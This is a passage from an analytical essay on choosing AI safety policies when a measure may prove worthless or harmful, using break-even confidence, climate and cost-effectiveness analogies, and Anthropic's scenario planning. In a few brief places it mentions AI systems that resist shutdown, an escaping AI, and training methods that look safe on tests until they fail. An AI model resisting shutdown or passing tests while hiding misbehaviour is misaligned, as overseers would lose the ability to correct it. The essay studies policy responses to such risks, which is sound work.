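| Measure | If the assumption holds | If it fails, direct effect only | If it fails, total effect | Expected direct effect at 60% | Expected total effect at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
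| A (collapses) | 8 | 0 | −4 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| B (reverses) | 9 | −3 | −3 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| C (steady) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

When the assumption fails, people are now in more danger under measure A, which does nothing, than under measure B, which does harm. A's expected result at 60% drops from 4.8 to 3.2, below B's 4.2. A government that screened only for direct harm would reject B and keep A, the worse measure.

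The government also needs more confidence in the assumption before it should prefer A to C. The two are equal when

8*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5,

which gives a *p* of 75%, up from 62.5% when A's failure had no side effects. Even compared with doing nothing, A is now worth having only if the assumption has more than a one-in-three chance of holding. Before, A could never do worse than nothing.

More generally, let *L* be the whole loss from failure, *H* + *R* + *qD* − *S*, and let *K* be the value of the best alternative. The measure is the better choice if

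*p* > (*K* + *L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*).

This threshold is the measure's *break-even confidence*. For A it is (5 + 4 + 0) / (8 + 4), or 75%.

With these numbers, B does better than A whether the assumption holds or fails, so a government that can choose B should never choose A. It should choose C if the assumption has less than a two-thirds chance of holding, and B otherwise. A's 75% threshold matters only if B is unavailable, perhaps because it would be illegal.

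Much of this depends on B's harm being visible. Governments might hide their abuse of data-centre inspections, and people would then keep trusting the inspectors. If B had the same hidden costs as A, its result after failure would be −7, and its expected result at 60% would be 2.6, below A's 3.2. A government comparing a collapse with a reversal therefore needs to know which one people would notice sooner.

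### Expiry dates, scheduled tests and failure signs

Noticing A's failure sooner would reduce both of its hidden costs. If they build up steadily until someone discovers the failure, discovering it in half the time halves the reassurance cost to 1 point. It also halves the chance of displacing the later measure to 25%, which brings the expected cost of displacement to 1 point. A's result after failure then improves from −4 to −2, and the confidence needed to prefer A to C drops from 75% to 70%.

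That still doesn't make A the best of the three. A can beat both B and C at some level of confidence only if its failure costs less than 1 point, which means cutting the lag to less than a quarter of what it was. If the government replaced yearly audits with monthly ones, and each audit always caught a failure, the cost would drop to a third of a point. A would then be the best choice when the assumption has between a 64% and a 73% chance of holding.

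An expiry date limits the lag by ending a measure unless the government renews it. Supporters then have to argue that the measure still works, so ending a failed one doesn't depend on somebody noticing the failure and campaigning for repeal. The renewal debate also gives legislators a regular chance to adopt something stronger.

However, an expiry date may end a measure that is still working. At 60% confidence that A works, halving its failure costs is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points. A working measure is worth 8 points, so the expiry date does more harm than good if the chance of a working measure lapsing exceeds 0.8 / (0.6 × 8), or about one in six. An expiry date is therefore a poor choice where a divided legislature would struggle to renew even a good law.

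Scheduled tests avoid that problem, but they have to check the assumption as well as the measure. For data-centre inspection, a government laboratory could find out how few chips it needs to train a model with a given dangerous ability.

How often to run such a test depends on how quickly the number of chips needed for training falls. Suppose inspectors visit every site with at least 10,000 chips, and a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today. By the slowest estimate of progress Barnett cites, developers could train it on fewer than 10,000 chips after about two years, and by the fastest, after seven months. A five-year review would be too late on either estimate. A test every six months would catch the change no more than six months after it happened, although developers who spread training over several sites could escape inspection sooner.

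Governments can also state in advance what would show that a measure has failed. For data-centre inspection, the sign might be a dangerous model trained outside the inspected sites. Otherwise, officials can dismiss each piece of bad news as an exception.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest judging every AI policy partly by how it affects evidence gathering. For example, open models might help researchers study risks, while closed ones might be easier to monitor. In the formula, evidence about a measure's own assumption shortens the lag and so reduces *R* and *q*. Evidence useful for other measures adds to *S*.

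Finding a failure sooner doesn't always reduce the costs in proportion. If legislators drop a strong bill in the first month, they may not revive it when they learn in the sixth that the weak law has failed. Tests also take money and expert time, which add to *c*.

### Carbon removal that never arrives

Climate researchers have estimated what happens when people rely on a measure that then fails. Many plans to limit global warming count on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century, for example by planting forests or running machines that capture the gas. The prospect of removal lets countries cut their emissions more slowly now. Nobody knows whether removal will work on that scale. If it doesn't, the loss will come from the cuts that countries put off while waiting for it. The failed technology won't itself warm the planet, so *H* is about zero.

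*Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) estimated this loss with a computer model of the world's energy system. In one scenario, policymakers in each decade expect large-scale carbon dioxide removal in the next, but it never happens. Warming then exceeds the target by 0.2 to 0.3°C. For a target of 1.75°C, the world overshoots its remaining budget of 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by more than 400 billion tonnes.

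In another scenario, policymakers realise after a decade that removal has failed. They can still limit warming to 2°C by cutting emissions faster, though at a much higher cost. In the model, they can no longer meet the 1.75°C target. Early detection therefore helps only if people still have time to do something else.

Grant and colleagues also calculated how quickly to cut emissions if removal might fail. In this version, removal becomes available after 2030 with probability *p* and otherwise fails, and policymakers choose the plan with the lowest expected cost. If removal is certain to work, the cheapest way to stay within 1.75°C leaves emissions at about 29 billion tonnes in 2030. With a 20% chance of failure, that falls to about 12 billion. Across the two targets, a 20% chance of failure called for 3 to 17 billion tonnes of extra cuts.

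Twelve billion tonnes is also about the right level if removal is certain to fail, so for the stricter target, a one-in-five chance of failure called for nearly the same cuts as certain failure. This is because the plan has to meet the target even if removal fails, which would be impossible after slow cuts. In the formula for *V*, by contrast, a 20% chance of failure counts for 20% of the loss, however large. People who believe the world must never reach a certain level of AI danger may prefer the stricter approach, but they would then have to accept very expensive precautions against quite unlikely failures.

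The precautions in the climate model are expensive. Meeting the 1.75°C target costs about 3% of world output over the century without carbon removal and 1% with it. Without removal, the cost peaks at 5% to 6% in the 2030s. If removal turns out to work, countries will have cut emissions much faster than the target required.

Those cuts can still be useful, though. If countries continue them and treat any removal as extra, warming at the end of the century is about 1.2°C. This costs only about 20% more than meeting the original target without removal. Grant and colleagues therefore favour separate goals for cutting emissions and removing carbon. Similarly, an AI company could install an unproven monitoring system but keep the release rules it would have used without it. That would keep *R* close to zero but make releases slower.

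The climate estimate shows how much harm false reassurance could do, but not how likely that harm is. Grant and colleagues assume that policymakers slow their cuts as far as the expected removal allows, and real governments might not. The estimate also depends on the rate at which the model discounts future costs. These scenarios use 5% a year, which favours delay. At 1%, a plan that relies on removal brings 2030 emissions down to 20 billion tonnes, so a failure of removal would do less harm.

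### A model that separates no effect from harm

In 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, published a cost-effectiveness model with separate outcomes for having no effect and doing harm. Users enter a range of values for each uncertain quantity, and the model runs 150,000 simulations.

In each simulation, the model randomly determines whether a project succeeds, then records its full value, no value or a negative value. The simplest alternative, reducing a project's value by 30% for a 30% chance of failure, may give the same average, but it wouldn't show users how often the project would achieve nothing. For example, a project with a 10% chance of removing 10 points of danger has the same average as one that always removes 1 point, but it achieves nothing nine times out of ten.

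In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about this research, Clatterbuck (2024) separates the chance that a project has any effect from the chance that the effect is good. In one set of assumptions by Clatterbuck's colleague Laura Duffy, a project has a 20% chance of affecting the danger at all, and any effect has a 55% chance of being good. The project therefore has an 80% chance of doing nothing, an 11% chance of helping and a 9% chance of doing harm. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the project would achieve on average only 2% as much as one that was certain to help. If the harm were half as large, it would achieve 6.5%. Clatterbuck concludes that a project that could reduce the danger enormously can be worthwhile despite poor odds and some chance of backfiring, but that these chances are extremely important for more modest projects.

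The 2023 model's default values describe a hypothetical AI safety project that costs at least $8 billion and has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it reduces the danger and a 30% chance that it increases it. The increase would be 30% as large as the reduction from a success. The project therefore has about a 1.9% chance of helping and a 0.8% chance of doing harm.

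In the online discussion of *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, one reader thought that $8 billion should buy better odds. A member of the team replied that making AI safe might be too hard to achieve with any amount of money, or easy enough to achieve without the extra money, and that even a good solution might be hard to get adopted. They accepted, though, that such a large sum might well be more likely to have some effect and less likely to have a good one. The team had planned to offer authoritative default values, but found this harder than expected and advised users to be sceptical of the defaults.

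The defaults are still useful for showing how much a model can miss by recording a failed project as zero. Let *G* be the benefit if the project succeeds. Its expected value is

0.0189*G* − 0.0081 × 0.3*G* ≈ 0.0165*G*.

If a project with no direct effect also causes hidden harm, such as false reassurance, that harm lowers the project's expected value by 97.3% of its size. Hidden harm worth 1.7% of *G* would reduce the expected value to zero, and a salvage value of the same size would double it. The chance of backfiring, which the model includes, reduces the expected value by only about 13%. For a project this likely to fail, what happens after it fails could matter more than the chance that it backfires.

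The 2023 model also draws each quantity independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a link between them could reverse a result. Confidence and false reassurance could easily be linked, because people are likely to take the most extra risk when they are most confident in a safeguard. A high *p* may therefore come with a high *R*, and a measure that seems almost certain to work could do the most damage if it fails.

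In 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a successor that divides donations among charitable funds. It can score each fund under eight attitudes to risk, from taking the average result to giving much more weight to avoiding harm. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that the cautious attitudes can penalise a fund for its chance of having no impact. This penalty reflects a donor's dislike of wasting money, so it can't replace *R*, which is the actual harm that follows a failure.

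Crowding out is harder to include. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that one funder can attract others or drive them away, but has too little data on what those funders would have done otherwise. It also notes that one group's mistake can hurt related projects' chances. This risk may be greatest in AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments. In the model, every project is also assumed to become less effective as it gets more money. The model doesn't distinguish a project that becomes less likely to succeed from one that becomes more likely to backfire or do nothing.

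### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this kind of calculation for the largest AI risks. They point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and that physics helps scientists estimate the risk of an asteroid impact. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment.

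In a 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of at least 100. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while a quarter of the specialist forecasters put it close to zero. Forecasters' track records can't settle which estimates are more accurate. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

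In the later Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can be sure whether some policies would increase or reduce the danger. One reader of the 2024 essay argued that if the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they may also be too unreliable to support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction.

The objection is less serious for the formula than it might seem, because *p* is the chance that a particular assumption holds, such as that dangerous training will still need a large site in two years, rather than the probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast AI milestones, since forecasters can build a track record on them. *Metaculus*, a forecasting website, collects many such forecasts. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by one of its product managers,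 defends probabilities partly because they let people see who has been right in the past. Other assumptions, such as whether two rival governments will keep an agreement, are much harder to forecast.

A government can also rank equally expensive measures against the same danger without knowing the probability of extinction. If the danger were a hundred times smaller, every number in the three-measure table would shrink a hundredfold, and A would still need 75% confidence to beat C. The size of the danger matters when the government decides how much to spend, or whether a restriction is worth what people give up.

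Another reader raised a problem that affects *B*. To judge a policy, a government needs to know what the policy would change, and that can't be worked out from an overall probability of disaster. People can compare deflecting an asteroid with leaving it alone. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to say what "doing nothing" about AI safety would mean. Comparing two safety measures is easier, since that uncertainty affects both.

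#### Break-even analysis

Governments often have to act without reliable numbers. For these cases, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of US federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, recommends *break-even analysis*, in which officials work out how large an unknown benefit would have to be to justify the cost. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) gives the example of a US rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. Officials expected the rule to cost at least $546 million, and on most reasonable assumptions the benefits they could price fell at least $200 million short of the costs. They went ahead because of benefits they couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child in the driveway. A critic can then ask whether those benefits are worth at least $200 million, which is easier to judge than their exact value.

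For measure A, the method replaces the question "How likely is the assumption to hold?" with "Is it more than 75% likely to hold?" Advisers whose estimates range from 80% to 95% disagree about the probability but can agree to choose A over C, and those whose estimates range from 40% to 60% can agree to choose C.

The government can also work backwards if it has some idea of *p* but none of *R* or *q*. The table shows how much A's failure could cost, through false reassurance and crowding out combined, before C becomes the better choice.

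| Chance that the assumption holds | Largest failure cost at which A still matches C |
|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0 points |
| 70% | 2 points |
| 75% | 4 points |
| 80% | 7 points |
| 90% | 22 points |

If a government is 90% confident that A will work, A is the worse choice only if its failure would do almost three times as much harm as its success would do good. That government can choose A without knowing much about false reassurance. At 65% or 70% confidence, it would need much better evidence.

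Sunstein suggests three ways to make the method more rigorous. Officials can set upper or lower limits on the unknown value. They can compare it with something they have already priced, such as a statistical life, which US agencies valued at roughly $9 million. If they can do neither, they can state what information is missing and under what conditions the measure would be justified. For A, that statement might be: "This measure is worth choosing over C if dangerous training is at least 75% likely to need large sites, provided that we would lose no more than 4 points if the measure failed." If new evidence changes either figure, officials will know to reconsider. In an article on financial regulation, Sunstein accepts that the method falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis, but argues that it still tests whether a measure would make people better off.

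#### What break-even analysis can't fix

In *Breaking Bad?*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably set limits on it. Saying that an assumption is "at least 80%" likely to hold may be as much of a guess as saying it is 85% likely. Officials may also become complacent after years without an accident, or work in organisations that discourage dissent. American agencies failed to anticipate that terrorists might fly planes into buildings, or that a deep-water oil rig might have a massive blowout.

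A limit on estimated benefits that leaves out rare disasters can reverse the result of a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 points and has a 95% chance of preventing 5 points of harm and a 5% chance of preventing 500. The most likely benefit is less than the cost, so officials might reject the rule. But its expected benefit is nearly 30 points, about three times the cost. Sunstein's method lets officials use expected values, which would avoid this mistake, but only if they have thought of the disaster and given it a reasonable probability.

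Farber also worries that such a simple method could make people overconfident. A's threshold of 75% is less precise than it looks, because it depends on four points of hidden cost that nobody has measured. The threshold would be 67% if the true cost were 1 point and 83% if it were 10. Officials should therefore publish a range of thresholds, and treat the method as inconclusive if their estimate of *p* falls inside that range. Farber considers the case for making break-even analysis standard practice unproven, and wants to compare the method with alternatives, including more formal ways of dealing with uncertainty and a plain description of what officials don't know.

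Break-even analysis also cannot settle Narayanan and Kapoor's political objection to restrictions based on contested beliefs. A company might learn from the analysis that a ban is justified only if an assumption is at least 75% likely to hold. If the company reasonably puts the chance at 40%, it knows exactly where it disagrees with the government but still has no reason to accept the ban.

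## When is a measure that may prove worthless still the right choice?

A measure can be the best one available even if it will probably do nothing. In his essay *On expected utility, part 2*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for this kind of choice in small steps. Suppose you would rather flip a coin that saves five people on heads and nobody on tails than save one person for certain. Suppose you would also rather flip a coin that saves fifteen people on heads and nobody on tails than save five for certain. Say you take the flip for five and it lands heads. Before the five are saved, someone offers you the flip for fifteen instead, and by your preferences you should accept. You should therefore have been willing from the start to give up saving one person for certain in exchange for two flips that save fifteen people if both land heads, even though this has a 75% chance of saving nobody.

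Three more flips, each tripling the number saved, would give a 3% chance of saving 405 people and a 97% chance of saving nobody. The average is still nearly 13 lives saved, and anyone who finds this gamble unacceptable has to say which flip they would refuse.

The argument is strong when everyone knows the odds, as with a coin toss. But nobody knows whether a new safety measure has a 5% or a 0.05% chance of working, and a failed measure can do more harm than a lost bet.

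### Large stakes

Winter and Bullock reason similarly about government spending. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that governments will have to oversee it to some degree and will need years to build the capacity to do so. If all this is true, they conclude, governments should be wary of counterproductive measures but should not worry about the price of any realistic measure that seems likely to do more good than harm. This is why they claim that even a 5% chance of helping would repay the cost a thousand times over.

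Suppose a programme costs $100 million and might prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year's world output. The programme has a 5% chance of working, and if it works, it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is then $5 billion, or 50 times its cost. It would still break even if its chance of working were only one in a thousand.

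This holds if money is the only cost and the programme displaces nothing better. If failure also does harm, such as by giving false reassurance, a measure with a small chance of success is much harder to justify. By the cost-benefit formula above, a measure that fails 19 times out of 20 is worth having only if the loss from each failure is less than a nineteenth of the gain from a success.

Money also stops helping when a programme needs something scarce. Bullock (2026) notes that Meta has offered leading AI researchers ten-figure pay packages, and concedes that governments probably can't compete with private salaries. Legislative time is just as hard to secure with money. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law.

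Repeated failures can also exhaust trust. If a government funds 20 independent programmes that each have a 5% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will work. If legislators lose patience after five failures in a row and cancel the rest, the chance drops to 23%. A government that wants to fund many such programmes should therefore say beforehand that it expects most of them to fail.

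Winter and Bullock do not apply their own argument consistently. They want governments to spend almost unlimited political capital, yet they object to a treaty banning frontier AI development partly because it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Supporters of a treaty could ask why long odds are acceptable for a government programme but not for a treaty. Winter and Bullock would have to answer that the treaty's chance is far below 5% or that it would do harm, and they do think it is a bad policy. Most of their recommendations have a much better than 5% chance of helping anyway, since reporting rules, whistleblower protections and better hiring would be useful in most futures where AI keeps advancing.

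### Betting on the futures where effort matters

Safety work does the most good in futures where success is possible but not assured. More research on safe designs adds little if existing methods are enough to make AI safe, or if nothing could make it safe. It can therefore be right to choose a measure for the cases in between and accept that it will be worthless elsewhere. Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, compares this to playing the card game *Magic* from a losing position. The player knows that most ways the game could go lead to defeat, but keeps watching for the ones that could still bring a win.

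Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out an early company plan of this kind, based on three scenarios:

- *Optimistic*: existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption.
- *Intermediate*: catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it.
- *Pessimistic*: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

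Anthropic expected its research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario. In the pessimistic scenario, its safety techniques would fail, but it planned to use that failure as evidence to persuade the world to stop. The research would then still have some value where it would otherwise be worthless.

Such a plan warrants suspicion because the intermediate scenario is also the most convenient one for a company that builds AI. It makes both the company's research and its continued access to powerful models seem necessary. Anthropic partly guarded against this by saying that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. How well that rule works depends on how well the company judges what evidence is sufficient.

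Ladish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk who expects humanity to fail to control advanced AI. In 2022 Yudkowsky warned against planning as if an unwelcome fact were false on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it is true. He allowed that a person might get away with this once, but argued that in practice people do it each time they meet another unwelcome fact and don't keep count. If someone makes five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Plans that rest on such assumptions also take resources from work suited to more likely futures, and Yudkowsky thought these plans were usually harmful as well.

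Planners can avoid this mistake by weighting each future by its probability, instead of planning as if the hopeful one were certain. Suppose a project would remove 5 points of danger if alignment is moderately hard. If alignment is very hard, the project would add 2 points, because it would help companies build stronger models sooner. Someone who simply assumes the moderate case sees a gain of 5. But if the moderate case has a 20% chance and the very hard case a 50% chance, and the project does nothing otherwise, its average gain is

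0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

If the project had no effect in the very hard case, rather than a harmful one, it would be worth 1 point on average and might well be the best use of the money. Weighting can therefore justify a bet on an unlikely future, but only after including the bet's effects in the other possible futures.

Yudkowsky went further and claimed that in a field this unfamiliar, a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. If he were even roughly right, the 5% in Winter and Bullock's argument would be close to zero. His supporting comparisons to rocket design and computer security are good reasons to lower an optimistic estimate, but they don't show that the right estimate is zero. A government that believed the right estimate was zero would have no way to choose between measures.

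Anthropic has since added more specific documents to its 2023 plan. The plan mentioned a future promise not to develop models beyond a certain level of ability unless the company could meet safety standards, and this became its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 of the policy relies less on hard commitments than earlier versions. Under it, Anthropic publishes reports that evaluate the catastrophic risks from its systems, given their abilities and the protections in place. It also keeps a roadmap of safety goals with dated progress notes. One goal was to find more substantial weaknesses in its safety classifiers than outside hackers had found for rewards. Anthropic reports that a new method matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months.

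One weakness of the 2023 plan is that a company can talk about three scenarios indefinitely without finding out which one it is in. These documents address this with regular reports and tests set in advance, which give the company more chances to find out. But Anthropic writes the reports itself, and its first one has at least one redacted appendix, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

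Anthropic's bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has already proved useful, even though no one yet knows how hard alignment is. In 2023 the company thought interpretability might be the best hope if alignment turned out to be fairly hard. By October 2026 it described interpretability methods as an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment.

### Measures that cover for each other

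A measure that would often be worthless can be the most valuable one for a government to add to those it already has. Suppose a catastrophe will happen unless at least one safeguard works. The government already inspects large data centres, and this has a 60% chance of working. The government can afford one more measure.

| Additional measure | Chance that it works | Chance that at least one of the two works |
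|---|---|---|
| Works in the same futures as inspection | 60% | 60% |
| Works or fails independently of inspection | 60% | 84% |
| Works only in the futures where inspection fails | 40% | 100% |

Even the measure most likely to prove worthless can be the best one to add if it works when the others fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) calculate that ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failure, would all fail in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they all failed under the same conditions.

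Two measures can look different but depend on the same assumption. A treaty limiting large training runs and a law licensing large data centres involve different officials and penalties, but both assume that dangerous training needs many chips. Neither does much once a few chips are enough, so a government that adopted both might wrongly think that one would still work if the other failed.

Developers can also keep a measure in reserve. Dung and Mai suggest having another way of training AI ready in case current methods produce systems that resist being shut down. If that never happens, the work may be wasted, like a fire extinguisher in a house that never catches fire. That waste is much easier to accept than the failure of a measure people were relying on.

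### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The best reason to check a measure for harm before uselessness is that some harm is permanent. A government can cancel a useless research programme and spend the money on something else. But if it uses AI monitoring to disable its opponents and end free elections, nobody may be left with the power to stop the monitoring.

Winter and Bullock apply a check of this kind when they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They accept that an escaping AI, or terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon, would call for quick and decisive executive action. But they point out that governments can abuse such powers, and cite a dispute in which the US Department of War seemed to them to be punishing Anthropic for positions it had lawfully taken in a contract negotiation. The government took or threatened steps that included shutting an AI company out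 of defence supply chains and forcing it to modify a model, and people might want it to be able to do those things in a real emergency. Winter and Bullock therefore give up some protection in the worst AI futures to avoid strengthening a government that might turn on its citizens. They prefer measures such as safety testing, which help a government protect people without giving it much more power to threaten them.

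The check can't be absolute, because almost every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of permanent harm. Winter and Bullock make this point about bans on developing advanced AI. A ban has its own small chance of leading to disaster, because advanced AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any finite benefit is therefore not enough to justify a ban. Governments have to compare how likely permanent harm is with and without one.

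A measure's collapse into worthlessness can also be permanent, if people discover it after the time to act has passed. Suppose a harmful rule adds 1 point of danger a year and legislators repeal it after two years, for a total of 2 points. Suppose also that a useless rule takes the place of one that would have removed 5 points, and nobody notices until it is too late to change course. The useless rule leaves 5 points of danger in place, more than the harmful rule added, and nobody can correct it. A government that checked only for harm would have stopped the harmful rule but missed the useless one, which was the more serious mistake.

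Some failures are likely to stay hidden until very late. In its 2023 plan, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI. In such a scenario, a training method that makes today's models behave well would keep passing its tests until it mattered, so the company would have no earlier failure to use as evidence to persuade anyone to stop.

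Winter and Bullock describe a similar danger for governments. If a government waits until the risks are unmistakable to hire experts and arrange secure testing, the "decisive window" for a proportionate response will probably have closed. Even a government that prepares early can miss the window if its agency has excellent testers but no agreed point at which to act. One reader of Bullock's article remarked that deciding when to use such capacity is harder than deciding to build it.

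The order in which a government tries measures matters as much as which ones it picks. If a measure's failure will be obvious within months, the government can wait until it fails before paying for a replacement. If the failure might not show until a catastrophe, the government has to have the replacement ready before anyone knows whether it will be needed, and should accept that preparing it may be a waste.

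### Disliking futility for its own sake

People may also avoid measures that could prove worthless because they hate the thought of having achieved nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues argue in *On the desire to make a difference* (2022) that this feeling can conflict with wanting the world to be better. They imagine Jon, who can join a rescue after a landslide. If the landslide is mild, his help will save two people and one will still die. If it is severe, his help will save six and 14 will still die. Someone who cares most about how much difference he makes would hope for the severe landslide. A safety researcher would make the same mistake by hoping that alignment turns out to be difficult so that their career matters.

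Jon's hope does no damage, because he can't choose the landslide. The feeling becomes harmful when people are uncertain and turn down a large but unreliable improvement for a small but reliable one. Greaves and colleagues illustrate this with a coin flip. In the table, the numbers measure how good the world will be, and *x* is greater than zero.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
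| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| Reliable help | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Unreliable help | 10 | 20 + *x* | 0 on heads, 20 + *x* on tails |

Unreliable help is the better choice, even though it achieves nothing half the time. Reliable help gives an even chance of a world worth 20 or 10, while unreliable help gives an even chance of one worth 20 + *x* or 10. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should therefore prefer unreliable help, however small *x* is.

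Someone who dislikes futility may still choose reliable help. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of the difference they make, they will choose reliable help unless *x* is more than 20. (Greaves and colleagues give this limit as 2.5, which doesn't match the square-root formula.) Such a person would give up a great deal of good to be sure they had contributed.

In this example, the unreliable option is futile only when the world is already doing fairly well. Similarly, a rule that restrains careless AI companies will achieve nothing if every company turns out to be careful anyway, but that would be no reason to regret the rule.

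The choice is different when a measure has no effect in the bad future. Suppose it adds 20 on heads and nothing on tails, so that the world is worth 30 or 0. A government that wants to avoid the worst outcome could reasonably prefer reliable help, which makes the world worth 20 or 10. But the measure that fails on tails also makes a difference of either 20 or nothing, so people who look only at the difference they make can't distinguish a measure that fails when it isn't needed from one that fails when it is needed most.

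Wanting to be sure of making a difference can do more damage when several people act on it. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors, Rio and Renzo, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. If both donors want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects, and together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would certainly have saved four lives and done no harm.

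AI safety funders could fall into the same trap. Suppose one funder can pay for a measure that works only if dangerous training needs large data centres, and another can pay for a measure that works only if it doesn't. Each has a good chance of wasting its money, but one of the two measures will work. If each funder instead chooses a modest measure that is certain to help, the world may end up with less protection. Greaves and colleagues show that avoiding projects with unknown odds can cause the same problem.

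The donors could solve this problem by caring about their combined impact. A single government that paid for both measures would see at once that together they cover every case. Separate agencies might not see this if each has to defend its own record to the legislature, since one of them is certain to have failed.

Greaves and colleagues suggest that people who dislike futility may really want their lives to be meaningful, though they do not call this wrong. Donors can reasonably want this when they spend their own money, but it is a much weaker excuse for officials, whose job is to protect the public.

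A better defence of avoiding long shots is that it can be a useful habit. People often know more about what a project will change than about how the world will go without it, and when a project has a small chance of an enormous benefit, its supporters can easily exaggerate both the chance and the benefit. An official is right to demand good evidence that the chance is 5%. But if the evidence is good and the same people and time have no better use, the 95% chance of achieving nothing is no longer a reason to refuse.
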